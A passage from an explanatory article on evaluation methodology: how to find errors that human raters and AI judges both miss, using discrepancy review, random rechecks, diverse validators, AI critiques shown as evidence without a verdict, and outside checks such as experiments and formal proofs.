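| Only the model wrong | 50 |
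| Label and model both wrong | 50 |

The model is right on 900 of 1,000 answers, and 900 of its answers match the labels, so its measured accuracy of 90% happens to be correct. A perfect review of the 100 mismatches corrects 50 labels. The model now matches 950 labels and appears to be 95% accurate, although its answers haven't changed. The labels are better, but wherever a label is still wrong, the model's answer is wrong in the same way.

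Medical researchers call this approach discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for testing without a perfect reference, says it is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* used it more safely by investigating samples on which two tests disagreed and reporting the findings without using them to recalculate the new test's performance.

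Evaluators can reduce the bias by also reviewing a random sample of agreements. In the earlier example of shared misses, the raters and the judge both passed 198 answers, about 34 of which contained a hallucination. A random 60 of the 198 would include about ten of these, so a reviewer with better evidence would have a good chance of exposing the problem. If the reviewer could recognise every hallucination and found none in the 60, the share of the 198 containing one would probably be below 5%. The reviewer should label each answer before seeing any existing labels or model reasons, and shouldn't know which answers are conflicts.

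Model flags are better for choosing items to review than for changing labels automatically. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a panel of language models flagged 97.4% of the translation errors that the author had labelled in a sample of 500. But about a third of the panel's flags (35.5%) were on translations that the author had labelled as valid. The 97.4% also leaves out any errors that both the panel and the author missed.

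### Why adding more models may not help

A larger panel of automated judges is cheap, but its members may all miss the same errors. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models check feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. Other models, or sometimes the same ones, had written the feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid.

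Most of the 14 validators recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback. If each had independently caught a fifth of it, all 14 would have missed only about 4%. Their actual rates varied, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that their errors overlapped heavily.

Changing the voting rule helped somewhat. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback, while rejecting any feedback that at least four validators marked invalid caught 30.9%.

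The researchers got better results by using human labels to estimate each validator's error rates and correct the validators' estimates of how much feedback was valid. With human labels for five systems, the largest error on the remaining system averaged 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the best voting rule. This correction doesn't identify the invalid feedback that the validators missed. It also assumes that their error rates stay the same for new systems and that the human labels are right.

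### AI critiques as an aid to raters

A critique can direct a rater to a possible error and leave the rater to check it. OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024), a model trained to criticise code, was an early example. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-AI Complementarity* that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. They also note a trade-off between making its critiques comprehensive and avoiding invented problems.

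Their own experiments at Google DeepMind tested which kinds of help work best. Raters checked sentences from Gemini's answers, for which the researchers had high-quality human labels. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, the raters' majority label was more accurate. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on these 280 sentences with different kinds of help.

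| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |

Showing raters only the evidence improved their accuracy when the AI was right and didn't reduce it when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made raters more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The best system used the AI's label when the AI's confidence was high and the majority label of raters who saw the evidence when it was low. This system was right on 91.3% of all sentences. In a later round, after the raters had gained experience, evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence reduced it.

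*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that help from AI mostly led people to adopt its correct answers. On questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestions were correct. Where the AI was wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

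The study also measured how often people could have corrected the AI without help. GPT-5-mini was wrong on 31.1% of the main test questions. It was wrong while people were right on only 8.9% of them. People therefore also failed on about 71% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 50% of all the questions. Some of this overlap probably comes from the questions being hard for everyone. The participants were also answering the questions themselves instead of checking a written answer.

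False alarms in critiques also waste raters' time. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) compared people and AI systems at finding usability problems in screenshots. False alarms made up between 0% and 14.3% of each person's reports, compared with 17.1% of Gemini's and 18% of ChatGPT's. The AI systems often reported faults that the screenshots couldn't show. Raters who have to reject many such claims may start to dismiss the correct ones too.

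As with other AI suggestions, raters should see a critique only after saving their own labels, and the critique should give evidence without a verdict. Evaluators can use planted errors to measure whether critiques lead raters to change more labels from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

### Evidence from outside the rating

A rater with different knowledge, or a test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, can add more independent information than another similar rater.

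| Source of evidence | What it can reveal | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Experts from different fields | Assumptions that people in one field don't question | An expert may not understand the main claim |
| Hidden answer key | A plausible but wrong final answer | The key may be wrong, or a right answer may hide a faulty step |
| Experiment | A prediction that doesn't come true | The test may not cover the conditions that matter |
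| Formal proof checking | A step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones | The formal statement may not match the original question |

The experts should have different relevant knowledge. For an answer about a medical trial, a physician could check the claims about the treatment and a statistician could check the analysis. Two physicians might agree on the treatment and both overlook a flawed comparison.

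Raters should also save their labels before they see an answer key, because a false key might mislead them as it misled Yeadon and colleagues' automated judges. If a rater's label differs from the key, someone should check both.

An experiment can settle some questions that reading can't. For instance, measuring a square with 5 cm sides would immediately expose the false area rule in the earlier example. Research proposals are harder to test. Ebadian and colleagues point out that researchers may have to run two designs to learn which is better.

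In formal proof checking, someone has to translate the argument into a precise language before a program can check every step. The program would reject a proof that every square's area is four times its side, but it would accept one limited to squares with a side of 4. So a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original claim.

### Choosing methods

On a small budget, the best first step is to recheck a random sample of the answers that every rater passed, using better evidence than the raters had. This can find naturally occurring errors that they all missed. For the company in the labelling plan, rechecking 60 answers at 12 minutes each would take 12 hours and cost $600 at $50 an hour.

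With more money, the company could also review conflicts and plant errors. If it had 34 conflicts, as in the earlier table of 300 answers, reviewing them would take about seven hours. Creating 40 planted errors at ten minutes each and having two raters label them would take another 15 hours. All three checks would cost about $1,700. Capture–recapture needs almost no extra labelling when two raters have already searched the same answers, but someone still has to match and verify the errors they found.

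For a high-stakes evaluation, such as one of medical advice, this plan should be both larger and stricter. Experts from the relevant fields should label every item independently, and evaluators should check claims against measurements, calculations or authoritative records wherever possible. They should also test the experts on about 200 verified errors from the same kind of work. If the experts catch 70%, the margin of error will be about six percentage points, compared with about 14 for 40 errors. A separate team should recheck a random sample of passed answers, and AI critiques can suggest further items to review. If these checks give different error rates, evaluators should report the range.

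None of these methods can rule out an error if nobody thought to plant one like it, every rater and model misses it, and the available evidence doesn't contradict it. For example, if an official reference gives the wrong drug dose and an AI system repeats it, every expert who relies on that reference may mark the answer correct. The first sign that the label was wrong may be a new source or a patient's reaction.
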